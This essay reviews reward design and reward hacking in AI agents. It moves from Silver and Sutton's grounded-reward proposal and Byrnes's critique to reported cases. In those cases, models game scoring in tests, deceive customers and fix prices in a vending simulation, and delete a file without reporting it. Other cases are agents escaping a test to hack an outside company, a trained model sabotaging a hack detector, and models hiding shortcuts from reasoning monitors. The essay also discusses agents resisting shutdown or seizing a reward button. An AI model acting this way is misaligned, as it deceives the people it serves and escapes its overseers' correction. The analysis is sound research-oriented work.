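Recent theory treats goals as part of what gives a reward its meaning. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards with the words of a language. They argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself and gets one only from the preferences over behaviour that the whole reward function represents. The "+0" experiment illustrates this, since the number was the same in every block and only the instruction determined its meaning.

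They also point out that goals combine differently from behaviour. Suppose a rat has learned one path that collects a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large cheese and a small pink one. If it now wants all three, averaging the two paths may take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. The rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a path. Devaluation tests measure a similar ability to combine what an animal wants with new information about the world.

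In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that goals also determine which experiences a learner treats as the same. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes as equivalent. If the person also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café become a separate group. The paper defines a goal as a ranking of the possible patterns of experience, and groups patterns that rank equally into one *telic state*. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer specifies the states first and then assigns rewards to them.

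Amir and colleagues extend this argument to artificial agents. They predict that agents with telic states would learn faster when reward is rare and depends on a long sequence, such as visiting several places in order and within time limits. Such an agent could remember the relevant details and ignore the rest. But this assumes that the agent already has a detailed enough representation of its goal. For the table-clearing robot, dishes in the bin and dishes in the dishwasher count as the same outcome if the goal is an empty table, but as different outcomes if the goal is to load the dishwasher. A robot that is still working out its goal from outcomes can't use that goal to decide which outcomes to group together.

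## Deployed systems and the case for rewards measured in the world

People usually rate a chatbot's health advice before anyone has followed it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that future agents learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They call an expert's opinion of an action *prejudgement*, because the expert gives it without seeing the consequences. A *grounded* reward comes from the environment itself.

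A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and an agent working on global warming could learn from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake was tasty after eating it. An expert's approval of the recipe would not count as a grounded reward.

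The main argument for grounded rewards is that prejudgement limits what an agent can discover. Suppose an expert rates a familiar exercise plan 8 out of 10 and a strange one 3, although the strange one would lower the user's heart rate twice as much. An agent that trains on these ratings will settle on the familiar plan, however many plans it tries. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that an agent that had learned physics from experts' reasoning 300 years ago might have thought in Newtonian terms, and one from 1,000 years ago in theistic terms. People got past those ideas by experimenting, and an agent would have to as well.

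Silver and Sutton have good examples of learners that went beyond human data. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But winning is the goal of chess, and a proof system can check every step of a proof, whereas heart rate is a much less reliable measure of health. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined.

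### Letting the user choose the measurements

Their answer is to let the user's goals and feedback determine which measurements count. A neural network would take in what happens between the agent, the user and the environment, and produce a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$:

$$r = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

Learning then happens on two levels. The agent looks for actions that increase $r$, while a slower process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. Suppose a fitness assistant starts with 1 point per 1,000 steps and 2 points per hour of sleep. The user complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the weight on sleep to 4:

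| Day | Reward with the old weights | Reward with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 5 hours of sleep | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| 10,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep | 10 + 16 = 26 | 10 + 32 = 42 |

The agent now prefers the second day. One complaint has changed how it scores every later day, which is why Silver and Sutton think a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

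They also expect the scheme to make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the feedback would change its reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that the scheme does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

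### What the measurements leave open

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the plan for steering it would fail. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It can drug the user to increase sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise forever and prevent anyone from switching it off.

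In the fitness example, a tracker on a paint shaker might record 200,000 steps while the user sleeps for eight hours. With the new weights, that day earns 232 points. It scores higher than any day of real steps with the same amount of sleep unless the weight on steps is zero, in which case the agent has no reason to get the user walking.

The second level matters a great deal because the user could notice the paint shaker and complain. Silver suggested in a podcast that a system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Byrnes replies that an agent could also score well by forcing people to give happy signals, or by changing the people. Byrnes imagines a system with 100 measurements to choose from and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every possible setting rewards something harmful.

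One part of the objection is that neither measurements nor reported satisfaction are enough to establish what people want. This is hard to dispute, since more data only leads a learner towards whatever causes the signal. The other part is a prediction that a capable agent would ruthlessly exploit the difference between what causes the signal and what people want. Byrnes makes this prediction about future agents that get nearly all their motives from reinforcement learning. He explicitly excludes today's language models, which take most of their behaviour from human text.

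### Whether correction can keep up

Developers already correct bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like it. This would fix the boat that circled for points. Byrnes expects the method to keep working for a while and to make companies a lot of money. It would fail once an agent is good enough at planning to see correction as an obstacle and work around it, for instance by hiding what it intends to do.

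A commenter on the essay suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might argue that alignment is a normal engineering problem because developers will have time to iterate before any agent can do irreparable damage. Byrnes replied that nobody can be sure the problem has a workable solution until someone finds one.

Another reader argued that reward hacking would limit an agent's abilities as well as its alignment, so companies would have to solve it before their agents became dangerous. For example, research agents rewarded for impressive papers would write papers that look good but describe ideas that don't work. Byrnes thinks companies could get around the problem by delaying the reward. A person would press a reward button only once the result was confirmed, such as after the money had reached the bank and a waiting period had passed. That person wouldn't need to know how to produce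 the result, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

Such an agent could be very useful without caring about its owner, but the arrangement would last only until the agent could seize the button. Byrnes also doubts that the arrangement would work for alignment research, where wrong arguments have convinced plenty of people. The other reader replied that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They disagreed about how far to trust a delayed verdict, but both thought that waiting for results helps with ordinary work.

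A reader also objected that human feedback would easily fix examples like forced exercise, because an agent in training is too weak to coerce anyone successfully and would get negative feedback for trying. The reader saw goal misgeneralisation, as with the CoinRun agents, as the greater danger. Byrnes replied that an agent that never stops learning also gets rewards in the new situations, so most such mistakes correct themselves, except when an action can't be undone or the agent avoids the situation.

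Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all accept that a measurement can fail to match what the user wants. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice and adjust the reward, while Byrnes expects that agents will one day be able to stop them from doing so. Current systems can show how well people notice and fix such problems while the agent is still fairly easy to correct.

### Users' approval as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals already in use. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which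 had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the ratings, the totals are

$$\text{frank: } 0.9 + 0.5\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.7 + 0.9\lambda$$

The frank answer wins as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

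A thumbs-up comes from the person who got the answer, so it is closer to a report of how the advice turned out than to an expert's approval of the advice. But the user usually gives it before the advice has had any effect. Someone who feels encouraged to quit a job may click thumbs-up tonight and regret the decision in a month. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

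The model generally did well on OpenAI's behaviour tests before release, though none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the model, but the measures included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial could easily repeat the error in the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

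OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind, but Byrnes also expects it to work on current models, so its quick success here doesn't settle their dispute.

The episode shows that users can approve of a model in a trial while its developer, looking at wider use, concludes that it is serving them badly. It does not show that the thumbs-up reward caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI initially judged that each change may have contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each change.

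### Money as the score

Money is easier to measure than satisfaction. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs has language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices and emails suppliers, and its score depends on how much money it ends up with. The score isn't used to train the model, so the benchmark shows what a model does when told that money is the goal, not what it would learn if money were its reward.

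In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year, earned more than any earlier model. It told a customer that a refund was on the way and then decided not to send it. It also misled suppliers to get better prices, and in a version with several competing machines it organised price-fixing.

The bank balance was accurate, but it didn't include the promised refund the business still owed a customer, or any harm to buyers from price-fixing. Measuring money more accurately would not have changed that.

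The reports can't show that the score caused the dishonesty. The phrase "whatever it takes" may have had as much effect as the money, and Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. Running the same model with instructions to earn money honestly would help separate the effect of the goal from that of the wording. It still wouldn't show how a model would behave in a real shop, where it might be more careful or meet temptations that the simulation lacks.

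### Success without doing the task

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one task that required making a program faster, o3 searched the memory of the running test for the answer the scoring program had already computed, and returned that.

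METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see how they were scored. This is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, such as the kind of work. A proper test would give the model the same tasks with the scoring visible in some attempts and hidden in others.

More recent models vary enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the results at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among them are:

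| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%, and so would one that cheated in 4% of its attempts in every scenario. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then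 finished without reporting it. The agent may have been seeking an easy success or may have been careless about who needed the file, but the deletion counts as cheating in either case.

Because every model faces the same scenarios, differences in task difficulty can't explain the spread. But the models differ in size, training data and training method, so the ranking can't show which of these matters. The three Google models also show that knowing a model's developer is little help in predicting its behavior.

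The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower range of cheating rates in its tests of hacking skills in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A Chinese account of the study, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. In one task that was impossible because of a set-up mistake, the model kept trying and ran code that contacted an outside internet service and set off a security alarm.

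The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable it is. Comparing five finished models can suggest this, but confirming it would require models that differ only in their training. The institute also warned against reading human-like intent to deceive into the results.

Some cheating has reached real systems. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Success on the evaluation was supposed to indicate hacking skill, and the agents did show some, but they used it against a company outside the test.

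Byrnes predicted in the 2025 discussion that AI companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty without any new ideas. The low rates for OpenAI's latest models fit that prediction, although the tests are different and the Hugging Face incident came more than a year later. They also fit Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct misaligned rewards by trial and error. Neither side expected current models to be beyond correction, so a falling rate of cheating is weak evidence for choosing between them.

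### Counting the cheats, and finding causes

Any measured rate of cheating depends on how well the testers recognise it. METR (2025) later released a collection of records of models at work, with 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. It also included 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without checking each by hand, and METR expected about 6% of those labels, or almost 500, to be wrong. The mislabelled runs may not all contain reward hacking, but they could include many more cases than the 103 that METR found.

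*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a person or language model, can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it doesn't cover any others they may find.

Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy, while the most common label was overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the times when nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show how often agents cheat. It also reflects what users notice, and people are more likely to report a deleted folder than a test that an agent quietly rigged.

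Experiments can do more to identify causes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

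Some of the experiments changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labeled "rejected". The verdict therefore had an effect, but even a rejected example showed the agents how to cheat. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. These results concern what agents read while working, so they don't show how the models became willing to cheat.

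### Cheating learned in training

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. A ranking of finished models can't test this claim, because whatever made a model cheat might also have made it worse in other ways. Anthropic had tested the claim more directly in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

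The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments used to train Claude, choosing ones where they knew cheating would work. One trick was to make a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so.

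Further training on human feedback only partly helped. The model then behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the cheating were much the same in both versions, so they can't have caused the wider misbehaviour on their own. It also mattered whether the instructions presented cheating as a violation or as part of the job.

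This is much better evidence about cause than a comparison of released models, because the researchers controlled what changed. It doesn't show how often the same thing happens in normal training, since they supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable environments. InternetUA mentions a further Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

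### A penalty for the wrong thing

Penalising a model whenever its written reasoning reveals cheating can, under strong pressure, teach it to hide its intent while it keeps cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A second model read the reasoning of the model in training, which lost reward when it wrote about cheating.

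On October 13, 2026, Google described doing something similar by accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it mistakenly penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Either or both could explain the 61% drop. The rise in unmentioned shortcuts is evidence that at least part of the drop came from the model writing about them less. Because this was an accident in one run, not a planned comparison, it can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker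 and colleagues also advise against putting strong pressure on that reasoning.

The result is more directly relevant to the dispute over correction than a low rate of cheating is. Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on people noticing when a reward has gone wrong, and here a correction made the problem harder to notice. The model didn't have to plan deception, because training favoured whatever avoided the penalty. A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it had improved, and had to check what it had done to find the shortcuts it didn't mention.
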